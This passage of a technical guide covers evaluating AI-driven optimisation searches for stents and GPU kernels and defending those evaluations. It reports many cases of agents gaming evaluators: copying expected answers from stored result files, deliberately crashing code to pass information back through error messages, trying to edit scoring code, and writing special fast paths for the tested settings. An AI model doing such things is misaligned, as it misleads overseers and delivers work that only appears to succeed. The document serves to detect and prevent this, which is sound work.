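For *Q*, σ is 0.0015, which gives the rebuild noise of about 0.004, or 2.5%, mentioned earlier. For the shortening, σ is 0.06 mm, which gives 0.17 mm. The team had these figures only after the searches had finished, when it rebuilt the winning designs. Rebuilding the starting design a few times would have taken about two hours per copy and given the tolerance in advance.

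A search tends to use whatever tolerance it is given. The team also tested several methods on a single bend described by four numbers, with 12 simulations each. The bend had to open as far as the original and shorten no more than the original did, with a tolerance of 0.001 mm on both limits. For each method, the table gives the best run with the tolerance and that run's best design under exact limits.

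| Method | Strain reduction with the tolerance | With exact limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 22.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 14.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Bayesian optimisation, a conventional method | 15.4% | 5.1% |

A thousandth of a millimetre may not matter to the part, so the first column isn't wrong. But the two columns give different winners, so someone comparing the methods could choose a column after seeing the results. The team had fixed the tolerance in advance and published both columns.

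For programs scored on test cases, the noise depends mainly on the number of cases. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. With 16 test questions, the final score exceeded the accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The standard error of a measured gain is

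*e* = √(*v*/*n*),

where *n* is the number of questions and *v* is the variance of the gain on one question. If *v* is 0.1, which is typical of their runs, *e* is 7.9 points for 16 questions and 2.0 points for 256.

Hu and Tang also derive how large a measured gain should be before a loop accepts it. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposed change and *s* the spread of the true effects. If effects and errors are normal and independent, the best threshold for a single decision is

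τ = −μ · *e*² / *s*².

If the average change does harm, with μ at −2 points and *s* at 3, the loop should accept a change only if it gains at least about 14 points on 16 questions, or about 0.9 points on 256. Over complete runs, however, a rule based on this reasoning did not beat simply keeping whichever version scored higher. This may be because a version with a lucky score is already hard for later versions to beat on the same questions. A larger test is therefore a safer choice than a more sophisticated acceptance rule. It made the reported scores more accurate, but it improved the final instructions only on a question-sorting task and not on school mathematics.

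### Deciding what a failure is worth

In the stent loop, a design that couldn't be built, meshed or solved used up one of the simulations and never counted as valid. It also got a *Q* of 0.25, far worse than the original design's 0.1604. To make honest attempts less likely to be penalised this way, the loop gave the agent up to 60 checks of its design files that didn't use up simulations. The engineer should also decide in advance which failures count as machine faults, such as a lost software licence, and repeat those runs.

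A careless default in the scoring code can give a failed candidate the best score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote an LLM judge's instructions to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of software closer to reference ratings based on experts' scores. One rewrite replaced all the grading criteria with a placeholder, so the judge's replies no longer contained any ratings. The scoring code silently entered a 3 each time. Because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the broken instructions.

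An evaluator can also fail a correct answer. In another of Wahi's cases, the scoring code crashed on a correct answer because the answer was a list and the code expected a different structure. A missing score should therefore alert the engineer as well as count against the candidate. *CORAL* (2026), a system in which several agents search together, stops an evaluation after 300 seconds by default and records a null score with the reason.

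Error messages need a limit too. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports two runs in which the model deliberately crashed its own program to send information back to itself. In one run, it first tested whether the text of an error would reach it, then simulated about 150 candidate rules during the evaluation and returned their rankings in error messages. This gave it the results of experiments outside the normal scoring, but no hidden test data. The same error reports had also revealed the evaluator's location on the disk in 120 of 131 failures, although no program used it. Returning only a short error code would have closed both channels, but it would also have made genuine bugs harder to fix.

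### Keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach

Wahi's agents reviewed commercial contracts, and in early runs they could browse the folders where earlier results were stored. They opened the result files and copied the expected answer to the current case. They scored 100% on one set of 47 cases, but the same agent instructions scored 68.1% in a clean environment without file access. Across six sets of cases, the runs with access all reached 100%, while clean runs ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

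Protecting the evaluator and hiding the test data require separate safeguards. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested both on agents that train machine-learning models. A scripted attacker tried to edit the evaluator and to read the test data during training. Each attack succeeded every time unless the safeguard against it was on.

| Protection | Editing the evaluator raises the score | Training can use the test data |
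|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Score with an untouched copy of the evaluator | No | Yes |
| Block test data during training | Yes | No |
| Both | No | No |

Atinafu and Cohen then ran agents instructed only to get a better score. These agents tried to change the evaluator in half of the runs, and none succeeded once the scoring used the untouched copy. Scoring this way added about 25–31% to the typical running time. The runs were split equally between two agent designs, so the rate of one half might mean that one design always tried to change the evaluator and the other never did. The models were also small. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the protection works than of how often a current agent would need it.

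Isolation adds running time and can also make failures harder to diagnose, because an agent that sees only a score can't tell why its design failed. To allow detailed diagnosis, *Evo-Bench* (2026) gives the agent that improves a system full access to its past attempts, the expected answers and the validation scores. Each new version of the system then runs from a fixed copy in a fresh workspace, without access to the answers, the scoring data or the improving agent's notes. The improving agent could still write an answer into the system itself, so *Evo-Bench* also has an LLM audit the complete records of every run.

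The stent project similarly let the agent read the code that draws the stent and the full results of every simulation, but the agent's sandbox had no network access and it never operated the solver or the judge. On a simpler test part, a flat plate with a hole, an agent could have written its own solver and run unlimited simulations. The rules forbade this, but the sandbox couldn't prevent it, so the team scanned all the agents' programs for code that might solve the plate. The scan flagged 13 of 746 programs, and a closer reading found that none of them solved the plate.

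The feedback an agent receives needs checking as carefully as the score. In one experiment, the stent team secretly shuffled the strain results among the bends. The agent then made 18 predictions of which bends would be most strained in its next designs. Fourteen matched the five worst bends in the false table, and only one matched the five that were actually worst. A labelling error in a results table could similarly send a search to the wrong part of the design.

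### Attacking the evaluator before the real run

The early calls that exposed the stent's percentage loophole cost less than three dollars in total. A trial like this is the cheapest way to attack an evaluator, and the skill-free designs that Ding and Do submitted to their neutron simulator cost little more. Physical or hardware limits, or a formal proof of equivalence, can close some gaps before any attack.

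*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how much ordinary precautions help. Agents built on 13 models from 2024 and 2025 worked on data processing, log analysis, file recovery and speeding up code. The first environment followed common practice, with scoring scripts and related data near the agent's files. In one task, an agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 took two steps, because it found a file that already listed the records and copied it.

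The hardened environment randomised intermediate results, verified each step, restricted file access, and protected the scoring files while rejecting output in the wrong format. This cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, a reduction of 87.7%. The rate of correct results hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the scoring files and enforcing the format had the largest effect of any single measure, a reduction of 41.5%, followed by restricting file access, with 36.9%.

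Even at a rate of 0.8%, by the earlier calculation, a gamed winner becomes more likely than not after about 86 candidates, compared with about ten at the original rate. Thaman also found that exploits became more frequent when the honest work got harder but the available exploits stayed the same. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, although the second increase is too small to be significant on its own. A rehearsal on an easy version of the task may therefore make the evaluator look safer than it is.

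Attacks can also run automatically. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, first examined 1,968 command-line tasks and found that leading models could cheat on 323 of them without seeing the test code. They then built a loop with three roles:

1. A hacker tries to pass the test without doing the task.
2. A fixer changes the test to block the successful attack.
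3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the loop discards the change.

The loop repeats until the hacker finds nothing new or the budget runs out. On KernelBench, attacks based on publicly reported exploits succeeded 62% of the time before the repairs and never afterwards. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a set of command-line problems, the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. The success rate of attacks that a stronger model devised by itself fell from 39% to 17%.

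The hacker could read the test code, which the agents in real use would not see. This helped it find an exploit that slowed down the old program instead of speeding up the new one, for a reported speedup of 93,862 times. A stronger model without access to the code never found this exploit in 49 attempts.

The solver was essential. For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved time by using a fixed reference program as the solver. That program never called the standard function for loading custom GPU code, so the fixer could block the function without the loop detecting a problem. As a result, the final test rejected every honest kernel as well as every attack. After an extra repair relaxed two of the checks, the test accepted 98% of one model's honest kernels, the same share as before the hardening, and still blocked all the attacks.

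Some tests cannot be fixed. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no check run there can show whether the agent overwrote the file.

Wahi found the copied contract answers through a mistake in the test. One case required the agent to report a full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reading of the contract would support, and the cheating agents passed it. Wahi now includes one impossible case in each set, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. An engineer could do the same by adding a kernel task with a required run time below the hardware's minimum. Wahi also lets simple mechanical checks overrule an LLM reviewer's approval, but the reviewer can never overrule the checks. Over about fifty rounds of optimisation, these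 checks rejected or reversed 13 changes, six of them because the pass rate had dropped.

Researchers should repair the evaluator before comparing search methods. *AgentDiscover* (2026), which describes an agent that plans its own search, found that several evaluators from earlier studies could be gamed. On a signal-processing task, its agent led the next best system by 0.9259 to 0.8229 under the original evaluator. Under the corrected evaluator, it led by 0.7948 to 0.7790, about a sixth of the earlier margin. Each figure comes from a single run, so the remaining lead could be due to chance.

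### What the stent search achieved

The main run tried 14 new designs in 35 hours, for US$19 in model fees. The thirteenth had a *Q* of 0.1085, 32% below the original. A rebuilt copy scored 0.1088 and still met every limit. Excluding the bends beside the fixed points, the most strained bend also improved by 32%, so the gain did not come from pushing strain into the few bends that *Q* ignores. The new stent's inner diameter is 0.007 mm smaller than the original's, which uses about two thirds of the tolerance.

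All these figures come from the reduced simulation. An earlier design was about 25% better than the original in *Q*, and the team had it tested in the independent full model, which also simulates crimping and damage to the metal.

| Measure in the full model | Earlier redesign compared with the original |
|---|---|
| 90th percentile of strain | 14% lower |
| Most strained bend | 24% lower |
| Damage at the worst spot, fully expanded | 63% lower |
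| Force needed for crimping | about 16% higher |
| Metal past the damage threshold | 8.6% of the stent, up from 7.0% |

The full model also shows a gain, but a smaller one, perhaps partly because it uses a different magnesium alloy. The last two rows matter more for setting up a search, because neither quantity was in the score or the limits. The redesign spreads strain away from the worst places, which is what *Q* rewards, so more of the metal exceeds the threshold. A new search could limit crimping force, but only with a simulation that includes crimping. The final design, with its 32% improvement, has not been simulated with the full model.

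### A conventional optimiser with the same problem

The team also gave the original stent to Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser that contains no language model. Tosca moves points on the surface of the part and was also limited to 15 simulations. Its objective was the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, with the amount of metal held constant, but a separate script scored its designs by *Q*.

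By the third simulation, *Q* had fallen by 10%, to 0.1444. Tosca's target kept falling, to 39% below its starting value, but *Q* rose again and stayed between 0.146 and 0.155. Strain had built up in small patches around the links and the fixed points. Tosca was not allowed to move these, and its target did not include their stress. The material data also ended at a strain of about 0.18. Beyond that, the simulation kept the stress constant, and the strain in the worst element reached 0.47.

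This result fits the pattern of reward hacking, but the team acknowledges that it is not a fair basis for judging Tosca. The set-up followed the program's own examples, and an expert might choose a better target, although two targets closer to *Q* did not produce a better design than the original in the team's simulations. When Tosca started from a better design, the agent's early one with uniform struts, it lowered *Q* by a further 14% and did not drift.

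The flat plate shows a milder case. Tosca's best hole had a peak stress of 95.5 MPa on its own coarse mesh and 109.4 MPa on the judge's finer one, because the coarse mesh could not resolve a sharp step in the edge. The agents' designs also looked 4–10% better on a coarse mesh. The agents knew that their designs would be judged on a finer mesh, and one explicitly allowed for this.

### What tight limits shut out

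Strict limits and checks also reject good work, and an unconventional design is more likely to fail them than a familiar one. On Terminal Bench, the hardened tests of Zhong and colleagues accepted 65.2% of a model's normal attempts, down from 76.1%. One repaired test compared a program's calculations with a reference, which stopped agents from faking the result but also rejected legitimate programs that solved the problem with a slightly different formula.

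The stent's limits have the same weakness. Most of them are the original design's values, and the team calls them engineering choices rather than clinical criteria. Regulators ask how much a stent shortens but don't set a limit. A design that halved the strain but shortened by 1.6 mm would fail, even if doctors would accept the trade-off.

However, an idea can still be useful after a limit rules out a design based on it. In the first round, the agent tried much longer struts between the bends, which lowered *Q* by 15% but left the stent too narrow. In later rounds it combined longer struts with other changes, and the struts in the winning design are a fifth longer than in the original. The fixed way of describing the stent restricted the agent more than the limits did. Tosca thinned the straight parts of the struts and moved the metal into the bends, which the agent's design files could not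 express. At the end of its run, the agent's first request was to control the widths of the straight parts and the bends separately.

It helps to separate limits on what a part must do, such as a minimum inner diameter, from limits on what it may look like, such as a fixed number of bends. The engineer should give up the first kind only if the users agree, while the second kind should be questioned more readily. The stent team gave the agent more choices between runs but never during one, so the same rules applied to all the designs in a run. Limits can also change between runs, as long as the engineer rescores the stored designs and the original design under the new limits.

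Keeping the rejected designs, with their scores and the amount by which each failed, shows which limit most reduces the achievable score. This record will include few designs that clearly break a limit, because an agent given the limits will seldom propose them. A short second search with one limit loosened can explore those designs. The best designs from that search need closer inspection than usual, since the limit may have been blocking an exploit as well as a good idea.

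## Testing the winner under conditions the search never saw

Even a sound evaluator with sensible limits scores candidates on a fixed set of cases, and a long search fits its winners to those cases. A *held-out test* evaluates a winner on conditions whose results never reach the search. It can reveal overfitting and exploits that work only under the conditions used in the search.

### Building the test

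The engineer starts by listing what will vary in use and by how much. For a bracket, the list includes tilted loads, weaker batches of alloy and holes drilled slightly off centre. A program will have to handle other input sizes, values and mixes of data. It may also run as part of a larger system, which is why the ICLR 2026 study of code agents timed its kernels inside a complete training run.

The test should include every kind of change on the list, because a hack can pass under one kind and fail under another. *KernelBench-Verified* describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The test inputs were all positive, and the kernel returned any input of the tested size unchanged, for a 374-fold speedup. It ran a proper ReLU on every other size, so it would have passed a test with new sizes, but it failed a test with negative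 numbers.

Other kernels fail when the input size changes. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports one that ran 28.9 times as fast as the original but had room for only 32 channels of data, so it crashed on an input with 37. Testing it with new values at the old size would not have revealed this.

The old design should go through the same test. AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026), a guide to the software from that project, describes running both kernels on each new input. If only the new kernel fails, the optimisation broke something. If both fail, the input may lie outside what the original was built for. The software doesn't run this check automatically, so an engineer has to remember to start it.

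### The transfer rate and the gap

Call a candidate a *win* if it beats the old design by a chosen margin under the visible conditions. The *transfer rate* is the share of wins that also beat it by that margin, with correct results, under the held-out conditions. The *gap* is the difference between the visible and the held-out score. For speeds, researchers often express it as a share of the visible speedup:

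gap = (*s*_visible − *s*_held-out) / *s*_visible.

Suppose five searches each deliver a program, and a win requires a speedup of at least 5%.

| Search | Visible speedup | Held-out speedup | Held-out output | Transfers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0× | 1.9× | Correct | Yes |
| B | 3.0× | 0.9× | Correct | No |
| C | 1.5× | 1.4× | Correct | Yes |
| D | 4.0× | None | Wrong | No |
| E | 1.02× | 1.02× | Correct | Not a win |

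Two of the four wins transfer. A test that checked only correctness would have accepted three of the four, including B, which is slower than the program it replaces.

For the three correct winners, the average speedup falls from 2.17 to 1.40, a gap of 35%. This figure excludes D, the worst failure, because D has no valid held-out speed. The gap is therefore misleading unless the engineer also reports how many winners stayed correct.

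### Why a reused test stops being held out

Choosing a design by its held-out score brings back the winner's curse. If ten designs are equally good and the test's noise has a standard deviation of 3%, the best score will be about 4.6% too high on average. A score that was used to choose the winner is therefore no longer a fair measure of it. The same bias arises when an engineer repairs a design that failed and then repeats the same test.

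Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, derives how large a test has to be to withstand repeated use. Suppose the test has *N* conditions drawn at random, scores span a range *B*, and the search receives *k* bits of information about the results. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, the measured score exceeds the true average by no more than

*r* = *B* · √(((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2*N*)).

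If a search runs for ten rounds and each round returns only whether the new candidate beat the current best, *k* is 10. Keeping *r* to a tenth of the score range with 95% confidence then requires about 530 conditions. If each round instead returns three precise speeds, it requires about 67,000. Gallego's own searches used three conditions per task.

These are worst-case guarantees, so a smaller test is still worth running. But even a winner chosen before the test needs about 150 random conditions for the same margin. One new condition can disprove the claim that a design works generally, but can't prove it. An engineer who expects several rounds of repair can draw several test sets at the start, use a new one for each decision, and add each used set to the visible cases.

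### Winners fitted to the tested settings

Gallego measured how often kernels that win a search fail on a held-out setting. The study used two suites of tasks for Apple's GPUs, with ten tasks from scientific computing, such as fluid flow and particle motion, and twelve from cryptography. Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, worked on them in separate searches of 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model rewrote the best kernel so far, and the search kept the new version if it scored higher on the visible settings, usually three per task. The prompt explained the score, and nobody asked the models to game it. Gallego kept one further setting per task out of the search and scored the final kernel on it once.

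Of the 65 searches, 53 ended with a kernel at least 5% faster on the visible settings. Sixteen of these wins (30%) did not transfer.

Every kernel received its settings, such as the input size, at run time, and the task descriptions required it to work for any settings. A kernel could therefore read a setting and choose different code for it. One task is a step in a cryptographic proof that uses polynomials of any degree. All the visible settings had degree 2, and in the fourth round Opus added a fast path for that degree, which it called "the benchmark case". The held-out setting had degree 3, so it went through the general code, which ran at 0.90 times the speed of the starting kernel.

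Gallego distinguishes four ways in which a winner can depend on the tested settings, plus a harmless kind of non-transfer.

| Failure | What happens | Example | Visible → held-out speedup | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Neglected settings | The kernel is fast for tested settings and correct but slow for others | Opus, proof step | 8.14× → 0.90× | 9 |
| B. Wrong code | Code that the search never ran gives wrong answers | Gemini, table lookups | 36.5× → wrong | 2 |
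| C. Disclosed setting | The task description named the held-out setting, and the model wrote a fast path for it | Gemini, hashing | 10.4× → 15.7× | 4, counted as transfers |
| D. Fit to the data | The method relies on the statistics or sizes of the tested data | Gemini, sorting points into buckets | 6.87× → 1.02× | 3 |
| Benign | The hardware leaves no room for a gain | Opus, sound waves | 1.26× → 1.00× | 2 |

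All nine kernels in group A gave correct results in the held-out tests and would have passed a check for correctness alone, but eight of them were slower than the kernel they were supposed to improve.

Reading the code for suspicious branches would catch many of these kernels, but not the worst regression in the cryptographic suite, where Opus sped up a multiplication routine by storing a small table for each thread. In the visible settings, each thread used the routine three times, and the kernel ran 2.1 times as fast as the original. In the held-out setting, each thread used it 15 times, the tables no longer fitted in the fastest memory, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times the original speed. Opus never mentioned that setting in ten rounds of reasoning.

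Gallego grades eleven of the sixteen failures as gamed, three as overfit and two as benign, so 21% of the wins were gamed, compared with the 30% that failed. Even 21% may be too high, because the wrong code in the two group B cases never ran during the search and can't have raised the score. "Honest error" describes those cases at least as well. The four kernels in group C count as successes. If they didn't, 33 of the 53 wins (62%) would have transferred.

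A result can also count as a transfer when its gain is much smaller than the visible one. In the bucket task, Opus's kernel counted as a transfer even though its speed fell from 8.36 times the starting speed to 1.18 times when the data became uneven.

The study is small. If the wins were independent, the true failure rate could lie between about 20% and 44%. Everything ran on one chip, with one search for each pair of task and model. An LLM assigned the grades, and a second LLM that hadn't seen them agreed on 15 of 21 cases. When Gallego repeated the search on the proof step, Opus wrote no special code for degree 2 but optimised the arithmetic for only one of two number systems. The held-out speed was again about 0.89 times the original. A repeat of the multiplication search produced no win.

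### Settings a model can guess

Three task descriptions had mistakenly named the held-out setting. Gallego reran those tasks with all three models, with and without the disclosure. Four of the nine winners contained a fast path for the held-out setting when the description named it, and all four disappeared when the name was removed.

The effect on performance is less clear. On one task, GPT-5.5's held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68 when the setting was hidden, which Gallego presents as proof that the leak had concealed a failure. But on the same task, Gemini's speedup rose from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus went from a wrong answer to a speedup of 2.29. With one run per cell, chance could explain any of these changes. Overall, seven of nine winners passed with the disclosure, and eight of nine passed without it.

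In one hashing task, GPT-5.5 wrote code for the test setting even though it was hidden. The setting was a width of 32 bytes, which the model could guess because a published standard uses it. The model had optimised every width it listed, and the kernel transferred well. However, a kernel that was fast at the standard widths and slow at all others would have passed the same test.

A hidden value protects a test only if there are too many possible values to list. Suppose a program has special code for ten values. If the tester picks from a menu of ten well-known values, the program can cover every choice. If the tester draws one of 100,000 sizes at random, the chance of a match is one in 10,000. Gallego proves a general version of this. If a program names at most *L* values, no value has a probability above μ, and special code can change the score by at most σ, then the expected inflation on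 a test of *N* random conditions is at most

2σ*L* · √(μ/*N*).

In two of the scientific tasks, the held-out grids were 192 and 1,536 points wide. Neither width is a power of two, so these grids exposed kernels that had special code for powers of two.

The proof covers only programs that name exact values. A program can still divide a wide range into a few bands and treat each differently, or use a method that suits the typical data, as in group D. So the engineer should draw sizes at random after the search ends and change the statistics of the data.

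### What other benchmarks held out

*KernelBench-Verified* kept the input sizes but multiplied the values by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. It used these hidden inputs only to check correctness and measured speed on the original ones. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, mostly because of a faster PyTorch baseline. The hidden inputs had the largest effect on single operations, where they cut the average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17.

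Some wrong kernels passed all four sets of values. One, by Kimi K2.6, computed an average over about a billion entries but matched the labels to rows instead of columns. Because both the entries and the labels were random, the wrong average was almost equal to the right one. Scaling or negating the inputs doesn't change that. A test would need entries related to their column's label to expose the error, for instance entries that usually have the same sign as the label.

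Younesian and colleagues tested coding agents on 196 tasks for AMD's GPUs, with eight hidden input configurations per task, including very small and very large inputs, lopsided shapes and prime numbers. They measured *conditional correctness*, the share of tasks where the new kernel passed, counting only those where the original passed. It was 91–100% when agents improved an existing kernel, but only 60–90% when they wrote one from a PyTorch description. Kernels that stayed correct mostly kept their speed. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the hidden configurations and was also one of the models tested, so the tests may miss some of the same errors it misses when writing kernels.

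In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues held out combinations of features. On its database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query, and one such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile rose by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program.

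Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap between visible and hidden test scores, but one of their cases shows that omissions can also produce this gap. They tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision. Nobody had optimised it against their tests, yet it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs it should have rejected. Its developers had used a test suite that contained only valid programs.

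Making the agents' visible tests harder by including combinations reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased the gap on the C compiler task by 25 points.

| Study | What it held out | Speed measured there? | Result | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego | One new setting per task | Yes | 30% did not transfer | Winners at least 5% faster on visible settings |
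| *KernelBench-Verified* | Input values | No | 14% affected | Problems, if any of seven models' kernels failed |
| Younesian and colleagues | Eight new configurations per task | Yes | 10–40% broke when written from PyTorch | Tasks that the original passed |
| Zhao and colleagues | Combinations of features | No | Gaps of up to 100 points | All runs |

These rates measure different things, so they can't be ranked. The 14% is the share of problems on which at least one of seven models failed. If each model failed independently on 2% of problems, about 13% of problems would be affected (1 − 0.98⁷). The 30% is a share of individual wins, and it includes kernels that gave correct answers too slowly, which *KernelBench-Verified* would have passed.

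### When new cases are not enough

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three strategies for evolutionary search on five tasks, using the same model for all of them. Each strategy ran 40 times on each task, for 200 rounds per run. In one task, programs had to schedule three workloads of 100 transactions each so that the workloads finished quickly.

| Strategy | Best score in 40 runs | Transactions scheduled |
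|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 255 of 300 |
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 of 300 |

The evaluator never checked that a schedule was complete. The only winner that did the whole job came last.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme version of the exploit. A study with three runs per strategy, more than most studies use, would have missed it about 85% of the time. The exploit also raised AdaEvolve's average to 4,766, ahead of EvoX's 4,255. If both gamed runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, below EvoX's average.

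An apparent gain can also depend on the number of runs, even when there is no known exploit. On a task about sending data between cloud regions, EvoX had the lowest average score per run of the strategies compared, but the highest best score across 40 runs. Comparing one run of each strategy would have given the wrong answer for anyone able to do 40 runs.

Oved and colleagues ran no held-out test, and new workloads alone would not have exposed the hack. A program that skips 99 of 100 transactions will do the same on a new workload, and the same evaluator will reward it again. A held-out test therefore needs its own check of the result, preferably one that someone else wrote from the specification. In this case, counting the scheduled transactions would have been enough.

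### When specialising is legitimate

Failing a held-out test doesn't always make a design bad. *KernelBench-Verified* kept input sizes fixed because fast kernels often depend on them. One kernel used a loop of exactly 64 steps, which let the compiler keep all the intermediate values in the fastest memory, and ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Two LLM judges classified it as a hack, but the researchers overruled them.

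Whether a specialised program is worth having depends on how often its users need the fast case. Let *p* be the share of the old running time spent on that case, *a* the speedup there, and *b* the speedup elsewhere. The new program saves time overall if

*p*/*a* + (1 − *p*)/*b* < 1.

For the kernel in the proof step, with *a* = 8.14 and *b* = 0.90, *p* only has to exceed 11%. One of GPT-5.5's kernels, for a mathematical transform, ran at 2.95 times the old speed on the visible sizes but 0.23 times the old speed on the held-out one, so *p* has to be at least 84%. In both cases, it is better to use the new kernel for the settings where it is faster and the old one everywhere else.

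The same applies to physical parts. A fan that always runs at one speed can be tuned to that speed. The engineer should state the operating range in the specification and test inside it and at its edges. For a part such as a bracket, which can't reject out-of-range loads the way a program can reject inputs, that range has to include foreseeable misuse.

### Second simulators and physical trials

A second simulator is a useful held-out condition if it differs from the first where the first is most likely to be wrong, as the stent's full model does. But two simulators can give matching results because they share an error. If both use the same table for an alloy's strength, and the table overstates it, a bracket that is too weak can pass in both. Before relying on matching results, the engineer should list what the simulators share, such as material data, supports, loads and omitted effects.

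Some failures appear only in a real object. A weld may contain a pore, a bolt may work loose, or two metals may corrode where they touch. A simulator can include such effects only if somebody thought of them and measured them.

A physical trial has its own fixed conditions. The evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers passed a physical test but would probably have failed in another room. So a trial should test several copies of the part, with different equipment and in more than one place.

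### Choosing the next test

The cost of a wrong decision determines how much testing a winner needs. Let *p* be the chance that the winner has a serious fault, *d* the chance that a test would find it, *L* the loss if the design goes into use with the fault, and *C* the cost of the test. The test is worth running if

*p* · *d* · *L* > *C*.

Suppose a faulty kernel in an internal program would waste €2,000 of work. With Gallego's 30% as a rough guess for *p*, a new test set that finds 90% of faults is worth up to €540 and probably costs far less. If the kernel passes, the chance of a fault drops to 0.03/0.73, or about 4%. Any further test is then worth at most about €80, so the engineer can put the kernel into use.

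If a bracket's failure would force a €5 million recall and the remaining risk of failure is 1%, a prototype test that finds only half of the faults is worth up to €25,000.

| Test | Finds | Misses | Can be the last step before full use if |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test set | Dependence on the tested cases | Missing physics; faults in a shared evaluator | A failure is cheap and easy to undo |
| Higher-fidelity model | Known effects that the first model left out | Errors common to both models | A failure would cost little more than a redesign |
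| Prototype | Effects that nobody modelled | Rare faults and slow wear | Tests cover the full range of use, and parts vary little |
| Staged release | Faults that depend on real users and surroundings | Damage that takes years to show | Each stage can be stopped before it does serious harm |

Tests should normally run from cheapest to most expensive, and the worst plausible failure should determine where to stop. If a failure could injure someone, the design needs a prototype before anyone depends on it, regardless of this rule or how well the design did in simulation. A staged release suits software that can switch back to the old version within minutes, but it is a poor first trial for a stent, which a surgeon can't easily remove.

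Each stage also has to last long enough to reveal rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses has a 95% chance of appearing within about 3,000 uses. If a service handles 10,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new program, reaching 3,000 uses takes about a month. The engineer should decide beforehand how many failures will stop the release, and keep the old version running until the last stage ends.

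## Finding gaming in code and logs, and making agents less prone to it

A held-out test can show that a winning candidate fails, but not which part of it is at fault or how many stored candidates share the fault. To find out, the engineer has to go back through the finished run, starting with the steps that take the least effort. Each step reduces what the next has to cover.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
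|---|---|---|
| 1. Look for jumps in the score | Exploits that bring a large gain at once | Small exploits, and exploits present from the start |
| 2. Compare the score with known bounds | Impossible results | False results that stay within the bounds |
| 3. Remove parts one at a time and rescore | The part that produces the gain | Two exploits that cover for each other |
| 4. Read the winning code or geometry | Special cases, deleted features, contact with the scoring software | Sound-looking code that suits only the tested conditions |
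| 5. Read the log | Copied answers, attempts on the evaluator, unreported runs | Whether an attempt changed the score |

### Tracing a gain to its source

Reviewers can look for gaming by plotting the best score against the number of candidates tried and comparing each new record with its parent. If forty rounds have raised a speedup from 1.0 to 1.6 and the next candidate scores 6.1, that candidate needs a close look. The jump may still be legitimate, like the 64-fold gain from skipping multiplications by zero. A smooth history is weak evidence that no gaming occurred. According to the appendix of the *Vulcan* paper, all fifty cache rules under-reported their memory, so the scores could not show a jump from a legitimate rule to a gaming one.

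Plotting quantities that the score leaves out, such as each evaluation's total time, helps reveal gaming. If a program's reported time falls by 60 milliseconds per run but the total stays the same, the program has probably moved work outside the timed interval. Comparing scores with the physical and hardware limits from the earlier sections then identifies impossible ones within minutes.

The third step is to find out which change produced the gain. Suppose the old program takes 40 milliseconds and the winning program is timed at 10. The new program merges two loops, reads its data in smaller blocks, and stores earlier results in a table indexed by the input's memory address.

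| Version | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Old program | 40 ms |
| Winner | 10 ms |
| Winner without the merged loops | 12 ms |
| Winner without the smaller blocks | 11 ms |
| Winner without the table | 36 ms |

Most of the gain depends on the table. The test identifies which lines the engineer should read first, but it doesn't show that the table is a trick.

Removing changes one at a time fails if the program contains two exploits that do the same job. If the winner also moves its work to a background thread, removing either the table or the thread leaves the other to hide the running time, so both look harmless. Adding each change on its own to the old program exposes them. For ten changes, this takes ten removals and ten additions, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024 runs.

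With a physical part, the engineer restores a feature instead of deleting code. If thickening the bracket's neck adds 60 grams but changes none of the three stress readings, the evaluator isn't measuring the neck.

When a winner has a long line of ancestors, the engineer can use binary search to find where the exploit first appeared. The engineer scores the middle ancestor with both the original evaluator and a corrected one. If the scores differ, the exploit was already there; otherwise it came later. Eight checks are enough for a line of 200, provided that descendants keep the exploit, which they usually do because losing it would lower their score. Everything descended from the first gamed ancestor then needs rescoring.

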